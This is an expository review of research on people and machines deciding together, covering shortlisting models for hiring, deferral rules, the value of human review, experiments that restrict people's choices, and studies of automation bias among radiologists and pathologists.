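Suppose A is the best of three items, the machine ranks them C, A, B, and the manager ranks them B, A, C. Each would choose wrongly alone. If the machine shows only C and A, it removes B, the manager's mistaken favourite, so the manager picks A. Donahue and colleagues call this a good event, meaning that the pair finds the best item when the machine alone would have missed it. In a bad event, the machine ranks the best item first but the person picks another.

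Every good event provably has exactly one bad event as its partner. Swapping the best item with the machine's first choice, in both orderings, turns each into the other. If all orderings were equally likely, gains and losses would therefore cancel. In the example, the good events have a total probability of 0.200 and the bad ones 0.172, and the difference is the gain of 0.027.

The same swap proves that, for any number of items above two, a shortlist of two beats either the machine or the person alone, provided that they are equally accurate and their errors are independent. Turning a good event into its bad partner removes exactly one inversion from the machine's ordering and adds at least one to the person's, so at equal accuracy the bad event is never more likely than the good one.

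The gain from having a person choose from a machine's shortlist can be small. In the Mallows model, each place in the machine's ordering is *q* times as likely to hold the best item as the place above it. With 500 applicants and *q* = 0.9, the software ranks the best applicant first for 10% of vacancies and in its top 10 for 65%. A manager with the same accuracy, choosing alone, would also pick the best applicant 10% of the time. Choosing from the software's top two must improve on this, but the success rate cannot exceed 19%, because the best applicant is on that shortlist for only 19% of vacancies.

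### Anchoring and unequal skill

The result depends on the manager forming an opinion independently. Anchoring is the pull of a first answer or ordering on a later judgement. In the extreme version of the model, the manager takes the machine's ordering as the truth and makes random errors around it. With *q* = 0.5, such a manager prefers the machine's first choice to its second with probability 0.667, whoever those two people are. The pair finds A with probability

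0.571 × 0.667 + 0.286 × 0.333 = 0.476,

which is worse than either alone. A fully anchored manager contributes errors but no information. Donahue and colleagues prove that full anchoring always makes the pair worse than the machine alone, however accurate the two are and however many items the person can choose from. In their simulations with five items and partial anchoring, the pair could still come out ahead if the anchoring was weak or the shortlist short. An employer could take from this that the software should show its 10 names in random order.

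Differences in skill also limit the benefit. For three items and a shortlist of two, a person benefits from a somewhat less accurate machine. The person's φ can exceed the machine's by up to 0.3 or 30%, whichever is smaller. Adding a less accurate person to a more accurate machine helps only if the two are almost equally accurate. The person's accuracy in choosing matters more than the machine's in shortlisting, because a machine that nearly always includes the best item has little room to improve.

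Suppose one party has *q* = 0.3 and is right 72% of the time alone, while the other has *q* = 0.5 and is right 57% of the time. In the model, the pair is right 69% of the time if the better party makes the final choice and 64% if the better party makes the shortlist. Either way, the better party would do better alone. If screening software is much more accurate than managers, this model supports letting it decide.

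Some of the model's assumptions understate how well the manager would do. The model gives a person who reads two files the same error rate as one who reads 500, although a recruiter who has 10 files instead of 500 can spend more than 31 seconds on each. It also counts hiring the second-best applicant as a complete failure. Other assumptions are too favorable, above all that errors are independent, since a manager and a program that read the same CVs will often misjudge the same people. The main results also hold in simulations with another common model of errors, in which each party sees every item's value with some noise. Experiments that restrict people's choices test the idea on real participants.

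### When the machine wants something else

The two parties in that model agree about which item is best. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In its example, Alice prefers route 1 to route 2 and route 2 to route 3, but one time in ten she mistakes route 2 for the best. A map program with different preferences shows her only routes 1 and 3. She never confuses those two, so she always takes route 1. A program that shared her preferences would have shown her routes 1 and 2 and left her error rate at 10%.

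The program helps Alice because its mistakes differ from hers. The model leaves out harm to the options themselves, which matters when the options are people. Hiding Route 2 harms no one, but when hiring software removes a strong second applicant to spare the manager confusion, that applicant loses a fair chance at the job. The employer's results improve and don't show the wrongful exclusion.

One program usually serves many people with different preferences. Song and colleagues show that a program without random errors gives the highest total benefit, but in some cases only a program with some randomness leaves every type of user better off than if they chose alone.

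*Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) models a process in which software screens applicants and a manager then hires. In this model, the more closely the software's criteria match the manager's, the lower the expected quality of the person hired. Vendors who train software to imitate a company's managers may therefore be removing the benefit of having two judges. A close match also weakens a common fairness rule that requires the software to select equally from different groups, because the applicants whom the rule adds to the shortlist are likely to fail an interview with a manager who shares the software's criteria.

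Unequal treatment at successive stages also multiplies. *Fair Pipelines* (2017) shows this, under certain assumptions, for two stages of hiring. Suppose qualified women pass the filter at 80% of the rate of qualified men, and those on the shortlist get the job at 80% of the men's rate. Qualified women then get the job at 64% of the rate of qualified men. An auditor who accepts a ratio of 80% would approve each stage but might reject the whole process. Blum, Stangl and Vakilian, in *Multi Stage Screening* (2022), look for ways to make an existing series of screening stages fair and efficient. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (2020), study fairness between similar individuals, whereas most of this work compares groups.

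Correcting such a pipeline from its own records is difficult. *Learning Fair Policies for Multi-stage Selection Problems from Observational Data* (2023) explains that each stage reveals new facts only about the people who passed the previous one, so the selective labels problem affects facts about applicants as well as their outcomes.

### Choosing which facts the decider sees

In the model of *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making*, the software may show at most *k* facts about a case, and the decider estimates the rest. A naive decider takes the facts shown at face value, while a sophisticated decider knows the software's selection rule and also draws conclusions from which facts it chose.

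The difference can be large. Suppose an applicant may have a certificate worth 1 point and experience worth 5 points, each with a probability of one half, and the software can show only one of the two facts. If the applicant has both or neither, it shows whether they have experience. Otherwise, it shows whether they have the certificate. A sophisticated manager can always work out both facts from the one shown. For example, if the software shows "certificate: yes", the manager can infer that the applicant has no experience.

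A naive manager who sees "certificate: yes" infers nothing about the experience and guesses 2.5 points, halfway between 0 and 5. The rule that is perfect for the other manager therefore gives this one an average squared error of 3.25 across all cases, 13 times the 0.25 that would result if the software always showed the experience.

Finding the best rule for sophisticated deciders is also computationally intractable in general, even when the software can show only one fact. For naive deciders, a computer can find the best rule in reasonable time if the software shows only a few facts. This is a practical reason to design summaries for people who take them at face value, since the designer seldom knows how a particular manager reads them.

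Showing people fewer facts can improve their judgments. The same paper simulated naive buyers judging 1,521 homes around Minneapolis from up to 43 characteristics, with the error set at 1 for a buyer who sees nothing. Showing all 43 characteristics reduced the error to 0.24. Showing the same 10 for every home reduced it to 0.39, while choosing 10 separately for each home reduced it to 0.16. But the selection program knew each home's reported value and picked the characteristics that would lead the buyer towards it. Hiring software doesn't know in advance how good each candidate is, so the gain in practice would probably be smaller.

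Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, give another reason to hide facts: the person may misread them. In their example a doctor estimates a patient's risk from three tests whose true weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The doctor believes the weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. Leaving out a test costs its true weight squared, and including it costs the square of the doctor's mistake about it. With all three tests the error is

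0.5² + 0² + 0.05² = 0.2525.

Without the first test it falls to 0.3² + 0² + 0.05² = 0.0925, although that test is the most informative.

The doctor then never learns to read the best test. If using a test once is enough to learn its true weight, showing all three causes a loss of 0.2525 the first time and none afterwards. Hiding the first test causes a loss of at least 0.09 every time, so teaching the doctor gives a lower total loss from the third patient on. Similarly, a company that adapts its summaries to what managers already understand could keep the managers at that level indefinitely. Someone also has to decide how many early patients should bear the loss while the doctor learns, which the model treats as a setting called patience.

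### Recommendations that are costly to reject

A manager can have all the facts, interpret them correctly and still follow bad advice for fear of the consequences of rejecting it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a recommendation as a default. The decider chooses between a safe action and a risky one, such as rejecting or hiring an applicant. Rejecting a good applicant costs the company *c*₁ and hiring a bad one costs it *c*₂. The company does best if the manager hires whenever the probability of a bad result is at most

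*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂).

The manager, however, pays an extra personal cost Δ for hiring someone against the software's advice who then turns out badly. This lowers the manager's threshold to

*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ).

Suppose both company costs are 1 and Δ is 2. The company wants the manager to hire anyone whose risk is at most 50%, but when the software advises against an applicant, the manager hires only if the risk is 25% or less. If the manager considers everything, including the software's advice against hiring, and puts an applicant's risk at 40%, the company would want the applicant hired, but the manager rejects them.

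McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why a person may be reluctant to reject a machine's recommendation. A bad result after a rejected recommendation may bring an audit or a complaint, and people generally feel losses more strongly than gains. They also note that a manager who turns down a good applicant rarely suffers for it, because nobody sees how that person would have performed. The selective labels problem thus affects the manager's incentives as well as the employer's data. Some evidence comes from courts. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, which is consistent with recommendations changing the consequences of a decision for the judge.

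In the model, Δ is the manager's personal penalty for rejecting a recommendation. When Δ is zero and the manager interprets the recommendation correctly, it never makes the decision worse. When Δ is large enough, even the best-designed recommendations can lead to worse decisions than no advice, because the manager stops using private knowledge. When Δ is small, the software should usually give the recommendation that carries a penalty for rejection less often. The software can also give no recommendation when it is unsure. If the manager faces no personal penalty in those cases, some rule for when to withhold a recommendation lets the manager and software together decide at least as well as either would alone.

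McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tried this approach in an online experiment where each person made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. The most successful software was designed on the assumption that people follow advice only where they are uncertain. People who used it did better than both people without help and the best algorithm alone. Because participants didn't risk trouble with an employer for ignoring the software, the experiment tested the design of the advice more than the fear of rejecting it.

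### Deferral

Deferral is a rule by which the machine decides some cases and sends the rest to a person. A simple version sends on the cases where the machine is least certain. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), pointed out that this ignores how well the person will do. Their method, learning to defer, trains the machine to minimise the errors of the whole system. In terms of a single case, the machine should pass it on if

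machine's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of the person's time.

In an invented example, the software misjudges 30% of applicants with foreign qualifications and a recruiter misjudges 35%. For applicants with career breaks, the software misjudges 15% and the recruiter 5%. A rule based on the software's uncertainty sends the applicants with foreign qualifications to the recruiter, which makes the results worse because the recruiter misjudges more of them than the software does. If the rule instead compares the software's error rates with the recruiter's, it sends the recruiter the applicants with career breaks.

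Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, divide the job between a classifier, which makes predictions, and a rejector, which decides who should predict. The rejector's task is difficult when the person has information that the machine lacks, such as what an applicant said on the phone, because the rejector has to estimate the value of that information without having it. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, argue that the classifier should change too, becoming good at the cases that people get wrong even if its average accuracy falls. More recent methods choose among several experts and set a separate cost for each expert on each case, as *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes.

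Deferral uses scarce human attention well, but a version of the bound still applies because the person can correct only the cases that the machine passes on. If the software is wrong about an applicant with high confidence, it rejects that applicant without human review. The employer will also struggle to find these errors because of selective labels.

### What a final check is worth

If a person reviews every decision instead, simple arithmetic gives the value of the review. The formula is bookkeeping, not a published result. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. An uncaught error costs *L*, a wrongly overturned answer costs *M*, and each review costs *r*. The value per case is

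*e*·*d*·*L* − (1 − *e*)·*f*·*M* − *r*.

Suppose the machine is wrong in 5% of cases, the reviewer corrects half of those errors, and an error does the same harm whether the machine or the reviewer makes it. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 25 of the machine's 50 errors. If the reviewer also wrongly overturns 2% of the 950 correct answers, that adds 19 errors and leaves 6 fewer overall. At 3%, it adds 28.5, and the review does more harm than good even before counting the reviewer's pay.

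| Error rate *e* | Errors caught *d* | Correct answers overturned *f* | Costs | Value per case before the cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 2% | *L* = *M* | +0.006*L* |
| 5% | 50% | 3% | *L* = *M* | −0.0035*L* |
| 1% | 50% | 2% | *L* = *M* | −0.0148*L* |
| 5% | 50% | 3% | *L* = 10*M* | +0.0222*L* |

The third row shows that a reviewer who improves the results of a mediocre machine can worsen those of a better one, simply because there are more correct answers to change to wrong ones. The last row shows why review can still be worthwhile where missed errors do serious harm, as with a missed tumour that a second scan would have found.

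Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, sort decisions by whether the person's first judgement, the machine's answer and the final decision were right. This gives eight combinations, which a researcher can use to measure *d* and *f*. In two of them the person overrides the machine. The override is corrective if the person was right and the machine wrong, and detrimental if the machine was right and the person wrong. If the final decision always follows the person and the machine when they agree, their definitions imply that the pair outperforms the machine exactly when corrective overriding is more common than detrimental overriding. The formula gives the same condition when costs are equal and reviews are free. In seven clinical case studies they also found what they call a dominance trap, in which a machine with a large advantage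 can reduce people's willingness to correct it, so that *d* falls at the same time as *e*.

The formula assumes that the reviewer sees the case. A manager who reads only the 10 shortlisted files never sees the wrongly excluded ones, so *d* is zero for those errors and the final choice does not guard against them.

A recruiter could instead check the 490 rejected files. If five of those applicants deserved a place on the shortlist, a recruiter who catches half of such errors and wrongly rescues 2% of the others would recover two or three good applicants and add about 10 weak ones. A wrong rescue does little harm at this stage because the manager only has to read one more file, whereas overturning a correct choice at the end loses the company a good hire. The main drawback is *r*, because the check takes almost as long as reading all the applications without software, so an employer would normally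 check only a sample.

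## Experiments that limit the options a person may choose

In the models, a shortlist helps people by removing options they would have chosen by mistake. Researchers have tested this idea by limiting people to options that a machine has approved. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues had 1,600 people play 16,000 rounds of a game about fighting a wildfire.

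### The wildfire game

The game shows a forest of 100 tiles, some of them burning. At each step the player puts out one burning tile. The other fires may then spread to neighbouring tiles, and each burns out after three steps. The score is the number of healthy tiles left at the end.

An AI agent trained on the game rates how useful it would be to put out each burning tile. The system rescales the ratings so that the best tile scores 1 and the worst scores 0, then offers the player every tile that scores within ε of the best. The ratings in this example are invented.

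| Burning tile | Rating | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Offered | Offered | Offered | Offered |
| B | 0.93 | | Offered | Offered | Offered |
| C | 0.6 | | | Offered | Offered |
| D | 0 | | | | Offered |

With ε = 0 the agent effectively plays alone, and with ε = 1 the player has no help. For values in between, the player gets a single tile when one stands out and several when the agent rates them about equally. By contrast, an employer's fixed list of 10 has the same length whether 3 or 30 applicants are strong.

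The system also gives every tile except the best a small random bonus, so a slight change in ε changes the average result only slightly. A search program can therefore try a few values of ε, drop the ranges that do badly and search the rest more closely. The best values were around 0.1.

At the best setting, players did 29.65% better than people playing alone and 2.31% better than the agent alone. The percentages measure a reward that falls with each tile that catches fire, so the first means that players lost roughly 30% fewer tiles. The agent alone was therefore already more than a quarter better than unaided players, and the human choices added only about 2%. The researchers appear to have picked the best setting from the same games in which they measured the gain, so the 2% may be a slight overestimate.

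A review of over a hundred studies, cited in *Humanwashing*, suggests that even a small gain over both the person alone and the machine alone is unusual. The wildfire system's settings include the agent alone and the player alone, so its best setting can't do worse on average than either. But the designer has to find that setting, which is easier in a game that gives a score within minutes than in hiring, where an employer waits months to learn how a hire turned out.

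### Compulsory and optional lists

A person who receives a single recommendation has to judge each time whether it is better than their own choice, and people often follow bad recommendations and reject good ones. If they must choose from the machine's list, they don't have to make this comparison. The wildfire player only decides which of the offered tiles to put out, and a poor choice among good tiles does little damage.

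Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested whether forcing people to choose from a list matters. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who had to say which of 16 categories, such as chair, truck or elephant, a distorted picture showed. When the list was compulsory, people had to pick a label from it, but when it was optional, they could also click "Other" and pick any label. People were right 76% of the time without help, and the image classifier was right 85% of the time.

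The researchers made the lists using a method called conformal prediction. They took 120 pictures with known labels and checked what probability the classifier had given the right label for each. Suppose it gave the right label at least 4% for 95% of these pictures. The list for a new picture then includes every label to which the classifier gives at least 4%. If the new pictures resemble the 120, the right label will be on the list about 95% of the time. The list might have one label for an easy picture and six for a hard one. Getting the right label on the list 99% of the time requires longer lists.

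People did better with compulsory lists than with optional ones at every competitive setting. As a hypothetical example of how this can happen, suppose the list contains the right label for 950 of 1,000 pictures, and people who must choose from it get 860 right. They get all 50 pictures whose right label is missing wrong. People who may leave the list get 15 of those 50 right, but if they also reject the right label on 25 pictures they would otherwise have gotten right, their total is 850.

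Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain their result with counts from the optional lists. People picked a wrong label when the right one was on the list more often than they picked the right label when it was missing. Some of those who picked a wrong label would also have done so from a compulsory list, so this explanation is incomplete, and the direct comparison of accuracy is better evidence.

A more recent experiment also suggests that people seldom depart from a list of options, even when they are free to. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people a language model's two most likely answers, with explanations, and let them give a different one. On 122 questions about which the model was unsure, people answered 28.4% correctly without help and 38.3% with it, while the model alone answered 37.7% correctly. The suggestions raised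 people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could have been due to chance. Participants also tended to stick with the first suggestion when the second was correct. However, they were not experts, and some questions were hard enough that participants who doubted the suggestions might still not have found the answer.

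The length of the list matters too. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), 450 people worked on three tasks. They were more accurate with lists that were longer when the machine was less certain than with lists of a fixed length, although both contained the right answer equally often. The variable lists were shorter on average, and people could see from their length how certain the machine was. A manager who receives 3 names for one vacancy and 25 for another can see that the machine was less certain about the second, which two lists of 10 would not show.

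### People who would have been right alone

A compulsory list can raise average accuracy while making some decisions worse. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, define counterfactual harm as a case in which a person would have succeeded alone but fails with the system. They assume that removing wrong options never makes it harder for someone to pick the right one. The harm rate is then simple to state:

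harm rate = share of cases in which the person alone is right and the list omits the right answer.

Suppose a list omits the right label for 50 of 1,000 pictures, and people working alone would have named 20 of those 50 correctly. The harm rate is 2%, even if the list helps people with 100 other pictures.

Researchers can estimate how often a list would cause harm before anyone uses it, by letting people answer unaided and checking which of their correct answers the list would have blocked. In the picture data, every setting that restricted people's choices caused some harm, and the most accurate settings exceeded a harm limit of 1%. A designer who wants less harm therefore has to give up some accuracy.

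An employer could use this method by having recruiters read all the applications for a few vacancies without software, then checking how many of the recruiters' preferred candidates the filter would have removed. The recruiters' preferences would have to stand in for the right answer, which nobody knows in hiring. The employer should also check who the removed candidates are, because a filter that removes few preferred candidates overall may still remove a large share of those in one group, such as people with foreign qualifications. Straitouri and her co-authors raise the same concern about differences between demographic groups.

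A list that works well on familiar cases can fail on unfamiliar ones. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) describes an experiment with 600 people and 1,000 possible labels. On ordinary pictures, the classifier's ten likeliest labels included the right one about 98% of the time. The researchers also distorted pictures with effects such as blur, frost and snow. For the 20 hard distorted pictures in the experiment, the list of ten included the right label only 8 times. A list whose length varied by picture included it 18 times but averaged about 60 labels. A hiring filter trained on ordinary careers may have similar trouble with an applicant who spent ten years running a family farm.

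All 600 participants could search the full set of labels, whether or not they saw a list of suggestions. The experiment therefore compares ways of presenting suggestions but doesn't measure how much people gain from being able to search beyond them.

### Ten drone emergencies

Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me a Choice*, measured both how people feel about a restricted choice and how well they perform. Their 274 participants watched ten 40-second videos from a self-flying delivery drone. Near the end of each video, the drone ran into a problem, such as a low battery or trees ahead. The participant then had up to seven seconds to choose an action, such as flying higher or landing. The screen always showed six actions, but depending on the group, participants could select one, two, four or all six, with any others greyed out.

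In the first nine emergencies, only one action saved the drone. The researchers never greyed it out, because they didn't want participants to lose trust in the recommendations. Participants offered a single action could therefore fail only by not clicking in time. Unsurprisingly, they were more accurate than everyone else, and they also decided faster.

More surprisingly, accuracy did not differ significantly between two, four and six actions, although the averages fell slightly as the number rose. Someone guessing at random would be right half the time with two actions and one time in six with six. The likely reason is how the researchers chose the wrong actions. They filled the lists of two and four with the actions people had picked most often in an earlier study, so even the shortest list included the most tempting mistake.

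Participants with one action felt less autonomous than those in any other group. They also found the task less meaningful than participants with two or six actions did. Motivation didn't differ significantly between the groups. Having two actions avoided most of the loss of felt autonomy, and having more brought no clear further benefit.

These differences grew during the experiment, though not steadily. Between the first and the fifth emergency, felt autonomy fell slightly in the group with one action and rose in the other groups. By the ninth, the gap had clearly widened since the start only for the group with six actions. The difference in meaningfulness appeared later. In the researchers' statistical model, the rating with one action fell by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale between the first and the tenth emergency, while the rating with four actions rose by 0.26. The last ratings may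 partly reflect the tenth emergency itself, in which no action could save the drone and every participant crashed it.

Among participants who could choose from at least two actions, those who felt more autonomous were also more accurate, by about five percentage points for each point on the autonomy scale. Faas and colleagues suggest that autonomy may improve performance. But success may also have made participants feel more in control, since they learned after each decision whether they had saved the drone.

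A ten-round game gives only limited evidence about a job that lasts for years. Faas and colleagues mention a case study of loan officers who mainly typed data into an AI system and passed its decisions on to applicants. Some began to manipulate the data to regain influence over the result. An employer that leaves its managers too little to decide may therefore make them unhappier and also get worse information from them.

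An employer could also use the findings to make managers feel in charge without giving them much control. Faas and colleagues warn that a few "pseudo-choices" may be enough to preserve the feeling of autonomy. A manager comparing 10 applicants may feel free to choose, although the software has already decided about the other 490.

### When the right answer is missing

In both the wildfire game and the drone study, people could still see the options they weren't allowed to choose. The wildfire system faded the excluded tiles, but a player could watch the fire spread from one and might be offered it at the next step. The drone study displayed the forbidden actions in grey. A hiring filter, by contrast, normally hides the applicants it removes.

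The picture experiments resemble hiring more closely, because the right label was sometimes missing from the list. The comparison of compulsory and optional lists also varied whether people could give an answer that wasn't on the list. But someone who looks at a picture of an elephant can recognise it even when the word is missing, because the picture is still on the screen. A manager who sees only 10 files has no evidence about an eleventh applicant.

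In a closer test, researchers would give managers shortlists that sometimes lack the best applicant. Only some managers could open the rejected files, and the researchers would record how many files they opened and how often they found the missing applicant. Such experiments seem to be very rare, and none of the studies above is one. Those studies show that a good list can help people choose, but they give little reason to expect people to notice a bad one.

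Research on human screening suggests that managers may not look closely at the options that pass a filter. The psychologist Lee Roy Beach studied how people narrow down their options before making a final choice. In that choice, people should use everything they know about each option, including what they learned during screening. But they may assume that the screening criteria are no longer useful for comparing the remaining options, since all of them passed. If a filter requires five years of experience, a manager who regards experience as settled might give an applicant with fifteen years no more credit than one with five. The same manager would also be unlikely to notice that the software had misread a date and passed someone with only two.

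Suggestions can narrow people's thinking even when every option remains open. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) cites a study in which designers who saw AI-generated examples tended to fixate on them and explored fewer alternatives. After studying the shortlist, the manager might therefore make little use of a button that opens the rejected files.

Another approach is to have the machine add to a person's list. In *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026), the AI's task is to recover what the person misses without degrading what the person already knows. In hiring, the recruiter could name some promising applicants first, and the software would suggest others without removing the recruiter's choices. But choosing those first applicants from 500 applications would use up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

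### Options or advice

When asked, people seem to prefer an AI system that leaves the choice to them. Yasmin Wiesenfeld and Oded Nov asked people how much guidance they wanted on health and finance. According to a summary in the blog post *People want recommendations from human experts, but "just the facts" from AI*, people wanted the options and a recommendation from a human expert, but only the options from an AI system.

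Two other experiments had similar results. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people tried different AI assistants in a negotiation game. Afterwards, 107 said they would prefer an adviser next time and 47 said they would prefer a delegate that acted for them, although the delegate had produced the best results for the group. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that people were more likely to refuse AI altogether when it would act for them than when it would only advise them on the same task.

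Not everyone prefers to choose for themselves. In *Personalised Recommendations in Mental Health Apps* (2021), 77.9% of users preferred having the app suggest an activity to choosing one themselves. Wiesenfeld and Nov point out that many people who say they want to keep control still use AI agents that make decisions for them.

A user who asks for "only the options" also assumes that the list is complete, or at least chosen neutrally. A chatbot that lists four ways to invest a pension has left out the others. The user may think the chatbot gave no advice, although its selection may have influenced the decision more than recommending one of the four would have.

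## Experiments in which people receive wrong machine advice

Researchers have measured how often people catch a machine's errors and how often they wrongly overturn its correct answers. They often do this by giving people some wrong advice and counting how often people follow it.

### Omission and commission errors in the cockpit

This research began in aviation. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and Mark Burdick used flight simulators to study how people behave when an automated aid fails. They distinguished omission errors, such as missing a drop in oil pressure because no warning sounded, from commission errors, such as shutting down a healthy engine because of a false alarm.

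Avoiding an omission error usually takes more work than avoiding a commission error. A pilot can avoid commission errors by checking the gauges on the rare occasions when an alarm sounds. To avoid omission errors, the pilot has to keep checking them as if there were no warning system. Similarly, a manager who doubts the software's favourite applicant can recheck one CV, but would have to recheck the other 499 to find good applicants that the software didn't mark.

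Recent experiments, many in medicine, deal mainly with commission errors, because the software gives a verdict on every case. A wrong verdict of "normal" falls between commission and omission errors, since it is advice but has much the same effect as a missing alarm. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of the few healthcare studies available by 2017, in which faulty decision support made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely.

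### Planted errors in mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 paper by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reports much larger effects. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

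| Radiologists | Number | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, although the most experienced group was very small. Its members had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that published the study. These radiologists still gave the wrong rating for more than half of the images with a wrong AI suggestion.

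These percentages compare images with right and wrong suggestions, not the same radiologists with and without help, so some of the wrong ratings might have happened anyway. In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans both with and without AI. Of the scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without help but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings, but the inexperienced readers clearly changed their answers because of the AI.

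Following advice that turns out to be wrong can be reasonable. Someone who is right 60% of the time alone does better by copying a machine that is right 70% of the time, even though they also copy its mistakes. The supposed AI was right for 28 of the last 40 mammograms, or 70%. If the percentages in the table apply to those 40 images, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% correctly and the very experienced ones about 71%. The inexperienced group would then have done better by copying every suggestion. They accepted most of the wrong suggestions but also rejected a fair number of right ones, so they weren't trusting the machine blindly.

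### A lower rate in pathology

Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts with a real AI model and found a much lower rate of automation bias. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the model's estimates on the screen. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and often wrong on the others. The experts' estimates were off by an average of about 12 percentage points with the model's help and about 14 without it.

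Direct DNA sequencing of a tumour needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues used 25% as the threshold for identifying automation bias. They counted a case when the expert's first estimate was on the correct side of 25%, but the model's estimate and the expert's second estimate were both on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%.

In 29 other cases, correct advice moved an expert from the wrong side of the threshold to the right one. The average estimate improved, but experts who followed the model across the threshold ended up with nine more wrong classifications than right ones. Both counts probably include some chance changes, because experts who repeat a difficult visual estimate after two weeks won't always give the same number.

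The 7% figure is far below the mammogram figures mainly because the two studies divide by different totals. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all assisted estimates, including those where the model was right. The table above includes only images with a wrong suggestion. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast imaging simulation, also tests for automation bias only where the AI was wrong. Dividing the wrong ratings that followed wrong suggestions by all 40 mammograms gives about 24% for the inexperienced radiologists and 16% for the very experienced ones.

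The remaining gap probably comes from differences in the tasks and the errors. Dratsch and colleagues deliberately made 30% of the suggestions wrong, and any wrong category counted as an error. In the pathology study, a wrong suggestion could lower an expert's estimate from 60% to 45% without being counted as an error, because both numbers are above 25%. Its measure also left out cases that the expert had already got wrong alone.

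The researchers therefore measured anchoring separately, using the formula

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × machine's estimate.

An expert who first says 20%, sees 40% from the machine and settles on 30% has a *w* of 0.5. In a statistical model of all 560 estimates, the experts' own first estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the machine's had 0.44. Giving independent advice a weight near one half can be sensible, so this result doesn't prove a bias. More worryingly, the experts still moved towards the machine's estimates when those estimates were poor, though less strongly.

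Half of the estimates had a ten-second countdown, which raised the weight people gave the machine's advice from 0.41 to 0.48. There were 19 cases of automation bias both with and without the countdown, but the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with it and 19 without it. Experts with more years in the job relied on the machine less.

### Good advice that people underuse

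Under-reliance means giving correct machine advice too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied it with 227 professional radiologists assessing chest X-rays. The experiment varied whether they saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve it. Accuracy here means agreement with the combined judgement of five chest specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

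The radiologists didn't ignore the AI, since their estimates moved towards its predictions. They became more accurate when it was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence. In simplified form,

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds).

For someone who weighs everything correctly, *b* and *d* are both 1. If *b* is smaller than *d*, the person gives the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement. Suppose a radiologist thinks the odds of pneumonia are 3 to 1, and the AI's evidence should divide those odds by 9. The correct result is 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. A radiologist with a *b* of 0.5 and a *d* of 1 divides the odds only by 3, the square root of 9, and ends up at even odds, a probability of 50%.

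The second mistake is counting the same evidence twice. The radiologist and the AI assess the same X-ray, so their opinions are often based on the same shadow. Suppose the odds of pneumonia were even before the X-ray, and the shadow triples them. The correct odds are then 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If the AI's opinion is based only on that shadow, a radiologist who treats that opinion as new evidence triples the odds again, to 9 to 1, or 90%.

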